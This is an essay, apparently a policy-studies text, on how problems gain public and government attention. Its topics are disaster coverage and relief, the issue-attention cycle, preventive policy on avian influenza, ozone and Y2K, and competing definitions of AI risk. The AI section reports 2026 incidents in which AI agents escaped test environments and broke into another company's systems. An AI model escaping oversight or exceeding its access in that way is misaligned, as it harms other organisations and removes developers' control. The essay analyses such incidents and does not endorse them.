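The competition may be less strict than this model implies. *Situation or Social Problem*, a study of 475 newspaper articles, found that coverage of homelessness varied in how far it presented homelessness as a social problem. If much of a newspaper isn't about social problems, a new problem can take space from other material instead of from a rival problem. Nisbet (2006) complained that researchers had done little to specify or test what makes attention rise and fall.

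### What the Olympics did to disaster relief

*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) is an unusually good test of whether competition for attention changes what a government does. It examines American aid to victims of natural disasters abroad. A US ambassador can declare a disaster, which immediately releases a small sum ($25,000 for most of the period studied) and allows the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance to send more.

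In 1998, a storm in India killed 250 people and affected 40,000. American television networks covered it, and two days later the US ambassador declared a disaster. Another storm in India, in May 1999, killed a reported 278 people and also affected 40,000. On the same day, a month after the Columbine murders, a student shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta. The networks covered the shooting but not the storm, and the storm's victims got no relief from the US government.

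Eisensee and Strömberg collected data on 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. The United States sent relief to 19 per cent of them, and about a tenth appeared on the network news. Comparing the disasters that made the news with those that did not would be a misleading way to measure the effect of coverage on relief, because worse disasters attract more coverage and more aid. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that affected coverage but was unrelated to how much help the victims required.

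Competing news met this requirement, and they measured it in two ways. They counted how many of the days just after a disaster fell during the Olympic Games. They also calculated "news pressure", the number of minutes the networks gave to their top three stories each day, averaged over the 40 days after the disaster. The day of the O.J. Simpson verdict in October 1995 had the highest pressure that year, when the top three stories took up about 16 and a half minutes of a half-hour broadcast. The Olympics don't affect how deadly a foreign earthquake is, and neither measure was related to the number of people killed or affected.

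Disasters during the Olympics were about 5 percentage points less likely to be in the news and 6 points less likely to receive relief. An extra 2.4 minutes of news pressure, which is two standard deviations, reduced the chance of coverage by 4 points and the chance of relief by 3. A disaster during the Olympics needed about three times as many deaths to have the same chance of relief as one on an ordinary day. A disaster when news pressure was highest needed about six times as many deaths as one when it was lowest.

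These figures also give an estimate of the effect of coverage. If competing stories keep four disasters in a hundred off the news, and three in a hundred lose relief, then coverage apparently determined whether relief was given in about three quarters of the affected cases. The full calculation, which combines both measures, gives an effect of about 70 percentage points, with a large standard error of 25. This estimate applies only to borderline disasters, which make the news if little else is happening. Coverage would not have changed the outcome for the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami, which would have received relief anyway, or for many small floods, which never would have. Across all disasters, Eisensee and Strömberg think the average effect of coverage is unlikely to be more than 16 points.

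Big news stories might also distract the officials who decide on relief, in which case television would not be the cause. To check, Eisensee and Strömberg left out the one-third of each year's disasters with the highest news pressure. The estimated effect of coverage stayed about the same, though it became much less precise. Leaving out four politically charged summer Olympics also made no real difference. But when they used the Olympics alone, they estimated an effect of 110 percentage points, which is more than a probability can change. That is probably just imprecision, since fewer than one in ten of the disasters happened near an Olympics, but it's a reason not to take the figure of 70 too literally. The study also can't show why coverage matters. Voters may demand help, or officials may want good publicity or take coverage as a sign that the public cares.

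### Slow disasters get less coverage

Eisensee and Strömberg also estimated how many people each type of disaster must kill to have the same chance of coverage as a volcanic eruption that kills one person. They held constant the country, the date and the number of people affected.

| Type of disaster | Share on the network news | Deaths needed to match one volcano death | Share receiving US relief |
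|---|---|---|---|
| Volcano | 30% | 1 | 27% |
| Earthquake | 33% | 2 | 21% |
| Storm | 14% | 280 | 17% |
| Flood | 9% | 674 | 22% |
| Epidemic | 2% | 1,696 | 12% |
| Drought | 4% | 2,395 | 30% |
| Food shortage | 3% | 38,920 | 13% |

The paper's introduction gives 40,000 as the number of deaths a drought needs, but the detailed results give roughly that number for food shortages and about 2,400 for droughts. A disaster in Africa also needed 45 times as many deaths as a similar one in Europe.

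The exact ratios are less reliable than they look. In the model, going from 10 deaths to 100 adds as much to the chance of coverage as going from 1,000 to 10,000, so a moderate difference in coverage becomes a very large ratio of deaths. Changing the estimate for droughts by one standard error would alter their ratio by a factor of about three. The data also included only 38 food shortages. But the order of the list is plausible, and Fetzer and Garg (2025) found a similar bias in a much larger collection of 135 million articles from 466 news sources in 123 countries. Foreign coverage since 2016 has favoured earthquakes, accidents and wildfires over floods, droughts and extreme temperatures.

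The last column of the table complicates the argument, because droughts received relief slightly more often than volcanic eruptions even though they were seldom on television. Droughts were also far deadlier on average, so they may still have received less help than they deserved. But the relief office could clearly respond to many disasters without prompting from the news, as specialists working in parallel are supposed to do, and publicity mattered most when the case for relief was borderline.

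### Downs's cycle

A problem can lose attention to a competing problem, but attention can also fade because people tire of a problem or discover what they would have to give up to solve it. The economist Anthony Downs made this argument about American domestic issues in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972). He called the process the "issue-attention cycle" and illustrated it with the environment, which had recently become a major public concern.

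In the first of the cycle's five stages, the pre-problem stage, experts or interest groups may be alarmed about a bad condition, but most people haven't noticed it. Downs thought conditions are usually worse at this point than when the public takes an interest. American road deaths were an exception, as they were still rising when Congress acted in 1966.

The second stage is "alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm". Dramatic events make the public aware of the problem, and people are confident that the country can solve it quickly. The Santa Barbara oil spill and a fire on a polluted river in Cleveland happened in 1969. Millions of people took part in the first Earth Day the following April, and by the end of 1970 Congress had passed a strict Clean Air Act.

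In the third stage people realise how much money a solution would take and what they would have to give up, since many people benefit from the arrangements that cause the harm. Cars produce smog, for example, but their owners want to keep driving. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, some avoid thinking about the subject because they find it threatening, and others get bored. By then another problem has usually reached its own second stage. In late 1973, for example, during the Arab oil embargo, Congress approved an oil pipeline across Alaska and blocked further environmental lawsuits against it.

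In the final, post-problem stage, the subject gets only occasional attention. This is still more than it got originally, because the agencies and programmes created during the surge usually survive.

As Gupta (2015) notes, these stages are the best-known part of Downs's theory. But Downs didn't think every problem goes through them, and he named three features of the problems that do. Most people don't suffer from the problem; its victims are usually less than 15 per cent of the population, though they may number in the millions. The suffering comes from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. And the problem is not, or is no longer, exciting in itself. Poor public transport had all three features in 1972. The urban poor badly needed buses and trains, drivers and the highway lobby benefited from rules that kept fuel taxes from paying for them, and late buses weren't exciting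 enough to make good television.

The environment, Downs's own example, does not fit these conditions well. He expected interest in the environment to decline more slowly than usual because nearly everyone breathes polluted air. The cycle may also apply beyond the domestic issues he had in mind. Salon (2010) compared *New York Times* stories about Hurricane Katrina, the 2004 tsunami and the Haiti earthquake, and concluded that foreign disasters get the same brief attention. But newspaper coverage alone can't show that the public went through Downs's stages of enthusiasm and discouragement.

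### What a surge leaves behind

Downs based the cycle on his own impressions rather than measurements. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested part of it by counting the 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when the US government set up, replaced or abolished a federal organisation. The paper also notes that Downs doesn't make clear whether people realise the cost of a solution before or after government responds. If people realise it afterwards, an agency already exists, with staff and clients who will defend it.

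Government organisational activity had a clear peak decade in almost every policy area. Two thirds of the changes in environmental organisations, for example, came in the 1970s and the rest in the 1960s. Peters and Hogwood compared the peaks in 12 areas with Gallup polls that asked Americans to name the country's most important problem. Organisational activity peaked in the same decade as public concern in seven areas and in the following decade in four. Welfare was the only area where government activity peaked before public concern. This pattern fits the view that officials respond to public concern, although comparing whole decades can't show much about timing.

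Peters and Hogwood report that activity was on average 66 per cent higher after a peak than before it, which supports Downs's view that a problem does not return to obscurity. That figure partly reflects the unequal lengths of the periods they compared. Their "1930s" covers less than seven years and their "1970s" more than twelve, which makes later activity look greater than it was. When their counts are recalculated per year, activity after the peak is higher in defence, international affairs and welfare, but lower in housing and transport. Some of these peaks also had little to do with public enthusiasm; Peters and Hogwood note, for example, that the Second World War did not end because the public lost interest.

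Much of the later activity replaced existing organisations. Such replacements made up 38 per cent of the changes in commerce in the 1930s and 76 per cent in the 1940s. Downs's example of a surviving agency, the Office of Economic Opportunity, was also replaced. President Johnson's government created it in 1964 to fight poverty, and it still existed when Downs wrote in 1972, but Congress replaced it in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981. A programme can still outlast both the public's interest and the agency that started it. Head Start, which the office launched to prepare poor children for school, is still running.

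Baumgartner and Jones add that a surge of enthusiasm can create a new policy monopoly. For example, Congress set up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1946, when hopes for nuclear power were high, and the commission controlled nuclear policy until the early 1970s. A surge can thus leave behind an institution that protects the public or one that mainly protects an industry, depending on what people hoped for when they created it.

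### Narrative numbing

*Focusing Events, Agenda Setting, and Narrative Numbing* (2026) argues that focusing events have lost some of their power since the COVID-19 pandemic. The pandemic brought a flood of information, much of it false, at a time of political polarisation. The paper claims that these conditions have made it harder for any event to hold the public's attention and for policy entrepreneurs to use stories about an event to argue for change.

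The evidence comes from 18 hurricanes, six before the pandemic, six during it and six after it. The researchers used Google Trends, which tracks how often people search for a term, to measure interest in each hurricane over a year. Interest was significantly lower during and after the pandemic than before it. Competition from COVID for people's attention could explain the fall during the pandemic, but it should have eased afterwards, so the continued low interest is better evidence for numbing.

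However, it remains uncertain why searches fell, and the fall itself does not show that misinformation or polarisation was the cause. With only six hurricanes in each group, differences in their strength or in the number of people in their path could greatly affect the averages. Google Trends reports searches for a term as a share of all searches, so a hurricane's figure can fall because people search more for other things. People may also have switched to following storms through social media or weather apps.

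Searches also measure public interest, not what officials do. In December 2024, a few months after Hurricane Helene killed more than 200 people in the American Southeast, Congress approved about $100 billion in disaster aid. Legislators could clearly still respond to a storm, although most of the money was for recovery, so it doesn't show that hurricanes can still prompt prevention.

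## Problems that build slowly or have not yet caused harm

Most of the problems described so far had already hurt people when officials took them up. Other dangers grow for years before anyone can identify a victim, and some have done no harm yet and may never do any. Arjen Boin, Magnus Ekengren and Mark Rhinard, who study crisis management, wrote in 2020 about the "creeping crisis", a threat that develops over a long time, with smaller events as warnings, and gets some attention but too little action. Antibiotic resistance is one example. DeLeo's *Anticipatory‐Conjectural Policy Problems* (2010) uses avian influenza to study cases in which officials have to act on a forecast. DeLeo later called this "anticipatory policymaking".

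People who want action on such problems can't point to victims. Candy Lightner could tell legislators about her daughter, but a campaigner for higher levees can't introduce them to the people who will drown in a flood ten years from now. Those people don't know that they will be victims, so they don't organise.

Forecasts are also uncertain, and an official who acts on one may be wrong. In early 1976 a soldier at Fort Dix, New Jersey, died of a swine influenza virus that scientists thought might resemble the one behind the 1918 pandemic. President Ford launched a campaign to vaccinate the whole country, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine. The pandemic never came, and doctors linked the vaccine to a rare form of paralysis. The government stopped the campaign that December, and the head of the Centers for Disease Control (CDC) lost his job. An official who waits for more research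 takes less personal risk, because waiting usually looks prudent at the time.

Even when a forecast is sound, the costs of prevention come before the benefits. A government has to fund a levee from this year's budget, but the flood it stops may come after that government has left office.

### Do voters reward prevention?

In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, Healy and Malhotra (2009) tested whether American voters give politicians a reason to prepare for disasters. They compared federal disaster spending in about 3,100 counties with the vote for the president's party in the five elections from 1988 to 2004. The spending included relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, and preparedness, such as flood control and training for emergency workers. They compared each county with itself at other elections and allowed for national swings.

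Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief. When relief spending in a county rose from $1 to $10 a person over the three years before an election, the party gained about 0.8 percentage points there, or roughly one extra vote for every $27,000 spent. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote. The government spent accordingly, averaging $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million a year on preparedness between 1985 and 2004.

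That balance looks like a costly mistake. Healy and Malhotra estimated that an extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented $7.37 of damage within a four-year election cycle, and about $15 over its lifetime. Their estimates are imprecise, with a standard error that implies a four-year saving of anywhere from about $2 to $13. They are also averages, and further projects would probably save less, because governments tend to do the most urgent ones first. But preparedness could still be a good investment even if each dollar saved much less than $15.

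The evidence is less clear for the suggestion in the paper's title that voters are shortsighted. Spending in the last year before an election had about the same effect as spending over three years. Voters also rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for work such as clearing debris. Only 0.4 per cent of preparedness spending went to individuals. Much of the difference in how voters responded to relief and preparedness may therefore reflect whether they received money themselves or only lived near a public work.

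Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024) report in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention* that, in a 2021 survey of 2,932 American adults, 69 per cent said government should put prevention ahead of relief and 20 per cent said the opposite. Most Trump voters and most people with little trust in government also favoured prevention. Respondents still preferred prevention after considering a list of arguments for relief. Gilens and colleagues also found that ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other ballot measures, which is useful evidence because those votes had consequences.

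The two studies can be reconciled. Survey respondents read a description of prevention before giving their opinion, whereas voters in a real election may never hear that the county has improved its drainage, and they can't reward spending they don't know about. Sean Gailmard and John Patty offered another explanation in 2019 with a mathematical model in which voters can't tell necessary prevention from waste. Such voters may sensibly reward relief, because they can see that it is needed.

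Bechtel and Mannino (2021), in *Ready When the Big One Comes*, found weaker support for preparedness. They asked Americans to divide $100 million between preparedness and relief. The median respondent gave 48 per cent to preparedness, which is far more than the government's actual share but does not show a strong preference for prevention. People who had been through a disaster gave no more to preparedness than anyone else. Telling respondents how much preparedness could save raised the amount by about $5 million, so information seems to have had more effect than experience.

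Politicians may also misjudge the public. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief*, a summary of research by Sarah Anderson, Rob DeLeo and Kristin Taylor, reports that legislators typically think people care more about help after a disaster than about preparing for one. Even if legislators are wrong about this, they may be right that relief wins more votes. In Georgia Tech's *Americans Want Disaster Prevention, No Matter Their Political Party* (2026), Nicholas Short tells officials that voters are unlikely to punish well-explained spending on prevention. Healy and Malhotra's results are consistent with that, since preparedness had no significant effect on votes. But an official with a limited budget also has to consider the votes that spending the same money on relief would have won.

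Support for a particular measure can fade quickly too. Healy and Malhotra note that in late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30 per cent of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees and pumps among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2 per cent of the city's voters named flood protection as their main concern about rebuilding.

### COVID-19 and the line between indicators and events

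COVID-19 began as a cluster of cases in one Chinese city and dominated American politics within three months. In *During Disaster*, DeLeo and colleagues asked whether it was a focusing event. They counted mentions of COVID-19, SARS, Ebola, and avian and swine influenza in the *Congressional Record* and the *New York Times* for each quarter from the start of 1995 to the third quarter of 2020, and related these counts to the number of cases worldwide.

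They report that an increase of one standard deviation in COVID cases, about 1.7 million, raised the number of entries in the *Congressional Record* by almost 70 per cent. They took this from a coefficient of 0.706. However, they used a negative binomial model, which normally predicts the logarithm of a count. On that reading, entries roughly doubled, because exp(0.706) is about 2.0. This recalculation does not appear in the paper, but the model's intercept of 3.238 supports it. The intercept corresponds to about 25 entries in a quarter if it is a logarithm, which is more plausible, given an average of 40, than the three or so it would mean as a plain count.

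The same conversion turns the paper's "more than 300%" increase in *Times* stories into a thirtyfold increase, which is too large to take literally. Countries reported about 9.5 million cases in the second quarter of 2020, or more than five standard deviations, and multiplying by 30 for each standard deviation would give billions of articles. COVID also appears in only the last few quarters of the data. The model is good evidence that COVID got far more attention than earlier outbreaks, but not of how much attention each additional case attracted.

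The result for avian influenza is more relevant to problems that have not yet done much harm. An increase of one standard deviation, only about eight human cases, was associated with 37 per cent more entries in the *Congressional Record*, by the same conversion. It had no detectable effect on coverage in the *Times*. Members of Congress were apparently responding to what the virus might do, without needing heavy newspaper coverage to prompt them.

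COVID only partly met Birkland's criteria for a focusing event. It was rare and plainly harmful, but it was global and took weeks to reach the United States. DeLeo and colleagues also conclude that officials knew about it before the public did. The gap was short at first. China reported the cluster on 31 December 2019, the *Times* covered it on 6 January, and the CDC activated its emergency management structure the next day. Better evidence for their conclusion comes from later reporting that President Trump knew how serious the virus was while he was playing it down in public.

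Congress passed eleven laws on COVID between March and August 2020, including an $8.3 billion public health package and a $2 trillion economic relief act. Nearly all paid for relief or relaxed the rules of existing programmes. DeLeo and colleagues found one clear case of learning, when Congress changed its loan scheme for small businesses after owners complained about the limits on how they could spend the money. None of the laws was meant to prevent another pandemic, but DeLeo and colleagues were writing during this one and expected reform later. In December 2022 Congress created a White House office for pandemic preparedness but dropped a proposal for an independent inquiry like the one into the September 11 attacks.

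DeLeo and colleagues concluded from these cases that indicators and focusing events are two ends of a continuum. When cases accumulate fast enough, people stop following the count and treat them all as one event, although they still notice milestones such as the hundred-thousandth death. The paper sorts problems by how fast the indicator rises and how long the effects last.

| | Lasts weeks to a couple of months | Lasts several months or longer |
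|---|---|---|
| **Indicator rises gradually** | Ebola outbreaks of the 1990s and 2000s. US policymakers paid little attention. | Avian influenza from 2003. Officials had time to prepare before a pandemic. |
| **Indicator rises rapidly** | Hurricanes, SARS in 2003. Attention jumps and soon fades, leaving small adjustments. | COVID-19. Attention lasts and several policy windows open, but most of the policy is relief. |

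A problem can move from one cell to another, as when a slow outbreak suddenly speeds up. This makes the table more useful for describing a crisis afterwards than for predicting one, since nobody in 2005 knew that avian influenza would stay in the gradual row. The table also has no place for a danger that has not yet produced any cases, such as a new chemical or an AI system that nobody has yet lost control of. Governments have nevertheless acted on a few such dangers.

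### Avian influenza and the memory of 1918

No American had caught avian influenza when Congress passed the preparedness laws of 2005 and 2006. The virus had first infected people in Hong Kong in 1997, when 18 fell ill and six died. The authorities there killed more than a million chickens in a few days, and the human cases stopped. The virus returned in 2003 and spread among poultry across Asia.

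In 2005, the 1918 pandemic, which killed perhaps 50 million people, drew attention to the risk of another much as a new disaster would have. That October, scientists announced that they had reconstructed the 1918 virus and that it had probably come from birds. President George W. Bush had read a history of the pandemic over the summer. On 1 November he asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for another, and Congress approved $3.8 billion in December. Advocates could describe a catastrophe that had happened and point to a virus that might cause another, and the recent failures after Hurricane Katrina also helped their case.

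Other governments also acted, agreeing in late 2005 to set up a United Nations office to coordinate work on influenza, according to Kamradt-Scott and McInnes. *The International Response to Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza* (2008) records that by November 2008 the international response was backed by more than $2 billion of public money, while the virus had killed 245 people since 2003. It also notes that culls and new rules for poultry markets affected the livelihoods of millions of people. Many of them were small farmers, who lost their birds to protect other people from a pandemic that might not happen.

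In Washington the measures had fewer opponents. DeLeo and colleagues note that laws passed before a disaster mostly prepare for the hazard and do little to make it less likely. Preparation can still help against a different threat. In 2020 the government used the 2005 law to shield COVID vaccine makers from lawsuits.

### Ozone depletion

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and F. Sherwood Rowland published a theory about chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. CFCs are so stable that they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light breaks them apart and releases chlorine. Each chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of molecules of ozone, the gas that screens out most of the sun's ultraviolet radiation, and less ozone would mean more skin cancer. Nobody had yet observed a loss of ozone, and manufacturers said governments should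 not ban a useful product because of a hypothesis.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978. Congress had already let the Environmental Protection Agency regulate substances it could "reasonably" expect to affect the stratosphere, so the agency didn't have to prove that any harm had occurred. No disaster prompted the ban. The theory that CFCs damaged the ozone layer linked spray cans people had in their bathrooms to skin cancer, which they already feared, and the remedy was cheap. Many Americans had switched to pumps and roll-on deodorants before the ban.

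The European Community had the same science and did much less. It asked for a 30 per cent cut in the use of CFCs in aerosols and put a loose cap on production. Britain and France had large CFC producers, and their publics were less worried. So the theory alone did not lead to strong controls, even with an easy remedy.

Attention then faded in the United States too. The ban had dealt with the most visible use, and new calculations made the danger look smaller. The National Academy of Sciences' estimate of eventual ozone loss fell from about 16 per cent in 1979 to between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984.

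In May 1985 Joseph Farman and two colleagues at the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. NASA's satellite had recorded similar values, but its software had flagged them as possible errors. NASA then produced coloured maps of what people soon called the ozone hole. The announcement had much of the effect of a focusing event, although only the discovery was sudden. The hole had been growing since the 1970s, and nobody could identify a person it had injured.

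In September 1987, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol, which committed them to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the century. People still disagree about how much the ozone hole influenced the treaty. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, argued in *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) that the treaty was not based on the hole, because scientists had not yet established its cause. Research flights over Antarctica produced strong evidence that chlorine was responsible only about two weeks after the signing. American manufacturers also expected new rules at home and preferred a treaty that would bind their foreign competitors.

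Benedick is probably right about the formal case for the treaty, but it's hard to believe that the hole had no effect on the ministers who had to approve it, so the spray-can ban is better evidence that governments can act on a theory alone. Later events fit the usual pattern more closely. After scientists confirmed that CFCs caused the hole, the chemical company DuPont said in March 1988 that it would stop making them, and in 1990 governments agreed to phase them out completely.

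### The year-2000 fault

Programmers in the 1960s and 1970s often stored years as two digits because computer memory was expensive. A program that read "00" as 1900 might calculate that a pensioner had not been born or that a new loan was a century overdue. A few specialists had warned about this for decades, but hardly anyone in government listened until the mid-1990s.

The year 2000 computer bug had a fixed date, which largely took the place of a focusing event. Supporters of most preventive measures have to argue about when the harm will come, and their opponents can always propose waiting another year. In this case everyone knew the deadline, and no legislature could extend it. People could also see the fault in advance by setting a computer's clock forward. Some failures came early, and in 1997 a grocer in Michigan sued the supplier of his tills because they crashed when customers paid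 with cards that expired in 2000.

Congress and the White House turned the deadline into a series of smaller ones. From 1996, Stephen Horn, a Republican congressman from California, gave federal agencies' progress letter grades that reporters could easily use. President Clinton appointed John Koskinen in February 1998 to coordinate the work, and that October Congress passed a law that made it safer for companies to share information about the fault. The federal government spent more than $8 billion on repairs, and the Commerce Department estimated the cost to the whole country at about $100 billion.

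Much of this work needed no legislation, because a bank that paid to repair its computers was protecting its own business. A company that stopped using CFCs in the 1970s, by contrast, bore the whole cost but shared the benefit with the rest of the world. This difference, as well as the date, helps to explain why so many organisations repaired their computers in time.

### When nothing happens

Very little went wrong when computer clocks reached 1 January 2000. The Pentagon temporarily lost the use of some spy satellites, and a hospital computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women. Many people concluded that the danger had never been real. Successful prevention can look just like a false alarm, because it removes the evidence that there was anything to prevent. Healy and Malhotra suggest that one reason voters give no credit for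 preparedness may be that they never see how bad the disaster would have been without it.

Places that did less can supply some of the missing evidence. Italy and South Korea started fixing the year-2000 fault late and also had few failures. The economist John Quiggin argued in 2005 that much of the spending elsewhere had therefore been unnecessary, and that organisations could have repaired most systems after they failed. Defenders of the spending reply that the late starters depended less on old software and benefited from repairs that suppliers had already made for other customers. Quiggin's argument is convincing for minor office systems but weaker for payment networks and air traffic control, where even a short failure could have done serious damage.

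Scientists can calculate what would have happened to the ozone layer without the Montreal Protocol. A NASA team led by Paul Newman simulated that world and reported in 2009 that it would have lost about two thirds of its ozone by 2065. The result comes from a model, but the chemistry is well understood, and the Antarctic ozone hole showed that the danger was real. Governments were lucky that they could point to visible damage and still act early enough to prevent most of it.

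Nobody can do the same for avian influenza. The virus may never have been able to spread easily between people, or the culls may have stopped it before it could. The vaccine laws were designed to help once a pandemic had started, not to prevent one, so the absence of a pandemic is no evidence that they worked or that they were a waste.

Officials can sometimes make prevention visible as it happens. In the late 1990s, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's Project Impact gave selected communities up to $1 million each to reduce their own risks. Healy and Malhotra found that the change in the Democrats' share of the presidential vote from 1996 to 2000 was 1.9 points more favourable to the party in participating counties than elsewhere, though they could not rule out other explanations. The new Bush administration cancelled the programme on 28 February 2001, the same day an earthquake struck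 the Seattle area. The programme later got some of the credit for limiting the damage there.

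## How AI risk has been defined and measured

Governments took up AI before they agreed on what problems it raised. Between 2016 and 2020 the US federal government issued dozens of strategies, research plans and statements of principle about AI. Schiff (2023), in *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, analysed 63 of them, about 2,300 pages, to find out which problems officials attributed to AI and what evidence they gave.

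The problem these officials mentioned most often was that the country might miss out on the benefits of AI. That worry, a shortage of skilled workers, the need for better systems, and security together made up 44 per cent of all mentions of problems. Five social problems (bias, inequality, civil rights, vulnerable groups, and whether AI systems act on human values) made up about 16 per cent. Officials knew about these problems, since 41 of the 63 documents mention bias at least once. But they often only named them in a long list. They also tended to treat ethics as a means to something else. For example, many wanted the public to trust AI so that more people would use it.

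Schiff also recorded every event and indicator that officials cited. Nearly 96 per cent of the events and 84 per cent of the indicators concerned the economy, foreign rivals, expert opinion or technical progress. By 2020 newspapers had covered wrongful arrests based on faulty face recognition, sexist hiring software and crashes of self-driving cars, but only ten documents mention a scandal, a disaster or a protest. The documents also rarely mention warnings about AI from Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk.

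The 96 per cent figure needs careful interpretation because Schiff counted as "events" things that Birkland would exclude, such as technical breakthroughs and computers winning games. It mostly shows that officials cited progress and competition much more than harm. One person did all the coding, and nearly all the documents came from the executive branch, so congressional hearings may show a different pattern. Schiff also notes that officials barely used the AI Incident Database, a public list of harms, but it opened only in November 2020, a month before his study period ended.

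Schiff suggests that officials took up the social problems that engineers seemed able to fix, such as privacy, and avoided those that would need redistribution or strict regulation. The subject has changed a lot since he compiled his list of 16 problems, which has no separate entry for AI systems escaping their developers' control or for electricity bills. Its "workforce" entry referred to a shortage of engineers, while the usual worry today is that there will be too few jobs.

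### Seven definitions

At least seven definitions of the AI problem now compete for officials' attention. They are compatible in principle, but each has its own causal story and implies a different remedy.

| The problem | Cause of the harm | Who gets the blame | Remedy | Main promoters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost competitiveness | Rules and delay let China get ahead | Regulators, states with their own AI laws | Research, data centres, fewer rules | The Trump administration, much of the industry |
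| Discrimination and consumer harm | Developers use biased data, and organisations trust the results | Developers, and the employers, lenders and police who use their systems | Audits, rights of appeal, civil rights law | Civil rights groups, AI ethics researchers |
| Misuse for weapons or cyberattack | Criminals or hostile states use a capable model | The attacker, then the developer with weak safeguards | Testing before release, limits on access | Security officials, some AI companies, members of Congress |
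| Loss of control | AI systems evade oversight and do things nobody asked for | Developers who move too fast | Outside evaluators, shutdown powers, limits on development | AI safety researchers, some company heads |
| Harm to children | Companies design chatbots to hold users' attention | The companies | Age limits, design rules, lawsuits | Bereaved parents, legislators of both parties |
| Lost jobs | Employers replace workers with AI | Employers and AI companies | Reports on layoffs, retraining, income support | Unions, some senators and company heads |
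| Data-centre costs | Data centres use so much power that others pay more | Technology companies and utilities | Separate electricity rates, local bans | Residents, consumer advocates |

Until about 2022, critics of AI most often defined its risks as discrimination. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The systems misclassified up to 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women but at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. In January 2020 the Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed, after software wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a shop video. Reformers could therefore cite the error rates as an indicator and Williams as a victim. In Stone's terms the cause was inadvertent, since nobody meant to build a system that failed Black women, and the remedy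 was to make people check for such failures. New York City, for example, passed a law in 2021 that required employers to commission audits of automated hiring tools.

Catastrophic risk became prominent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic joined hundreds of researchers in a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that covered almost every definition in the table, from biased lending to biological weapons. President Trump revoked it on the day he returned to office in January 2025. His own AI order aimed to remove barriers to American leadership, which was close to what Schiff had found in the older documents. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans after rejecting*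 (2026) reports that Trump dismissed last September's calls for a slowdown as a "conspiracy".

People often discuss misuse and loss of control together as catastrophic risk, but they lead to different arguments about blame. Misuse has a human culprit, while the obvious culprit in loss of control is a machine, which nobody can punish. Stone's examples of accidental causes include machines that run amok. A developer can therefore benefit when people say its AI "went rogue".

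California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, rejected this account when he sued OpenAI over its agents' break-in at the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, he dismissed talk of "rogue AI systems run amok" as science fiction, called the attack the predictable result of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and said OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs of escape. This is Stone's "calculated risk" argument. OpenAI replied that every major AI laboratory had identified the same difficulty. An industry-wide problem is harder to blame on one company, but it strengthens the case for rules that bind them all.

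The campaign about children has the simplest causal story. At a House hearing in November 2025, the chairman, Pennsylvania Republican John Joyce, said that companies design chatbots to maximise engagement, so the chatbots affirm harmful beliefs and encourage vulnerable users to hurt themselves (Hendrix, 2025, *House Hearing on the Risks and Benefits of AI Chatbots*). Nader made the same kind of argument about cars. The campaign also has victims legislators can meet. Megan Garcia, whose 14-year-old son killed himself after months of conversation with a chatbot, testified to the Senate in September 2025, and California passed a law on companion chatbots within weeks.

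Job losses are harder to turn into a story about blame, because thousands of employers make separate decisions and few say that AI was the reason for a layoff. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner proposed a bill requiring large companies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. The bill would create an indicator of these job losses, without yet offering a remedy.

Campaigners against data centres already have an indicator, since every household receives an electricity bill. In June 2025 the independent monitor of PJM, which runs the grid across 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois, attributed $9.3 billion of higher costs to data centres. People can dispute the monitor's method, but he has access to the market's own records, whereas most measures of catastrophic AI risk lack a comparable source of data.

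### The dispute over catastrophic risk

Some critics hold that catastrophic risk is too speculative to legislate about. California's Senate Bill 53, passed in 2025, makes the largest developers publish safety plans and report serious incidents. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objected in a letter that the law would make companies prepare for hypothetical risks instead of "actual, demonstrable harms" (Los Angeles Times, *Newsom signs AI transparency bill prioritizing safety*, 2025). The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made a more careful case in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, leaving time to correct mistakes. They would rather make society more resilient to many kinds of failure than base policy on forecasts of one catastrophe.

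The incidents of 2026 weaken part of this objection. AI agents have escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' computers, which shows that an AI system can act outside its developer's control. But nobody died in the break-ins, and they don't show how likely such failures are to kill large numbers of people. The dispute is now mainly about how large the harm could be and how soon it could come.

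Other critics say that talk of catastrophe distracts from harm AI is already doing. Gebru, the linguist Emily Bender and two colleagues argued this in March 2023, in reply to an open letter that called for a pause in AI development. They wanted regulators to concentrate on exploited workers, biased systems and concentrated power. CalMatters (2025) reports a similar complaint from critics of Senate Bill 53, who said that its definition of catastrophic risk leaves out disinformation, racism, sexism, environmental damage and systems governments use to deny people services.

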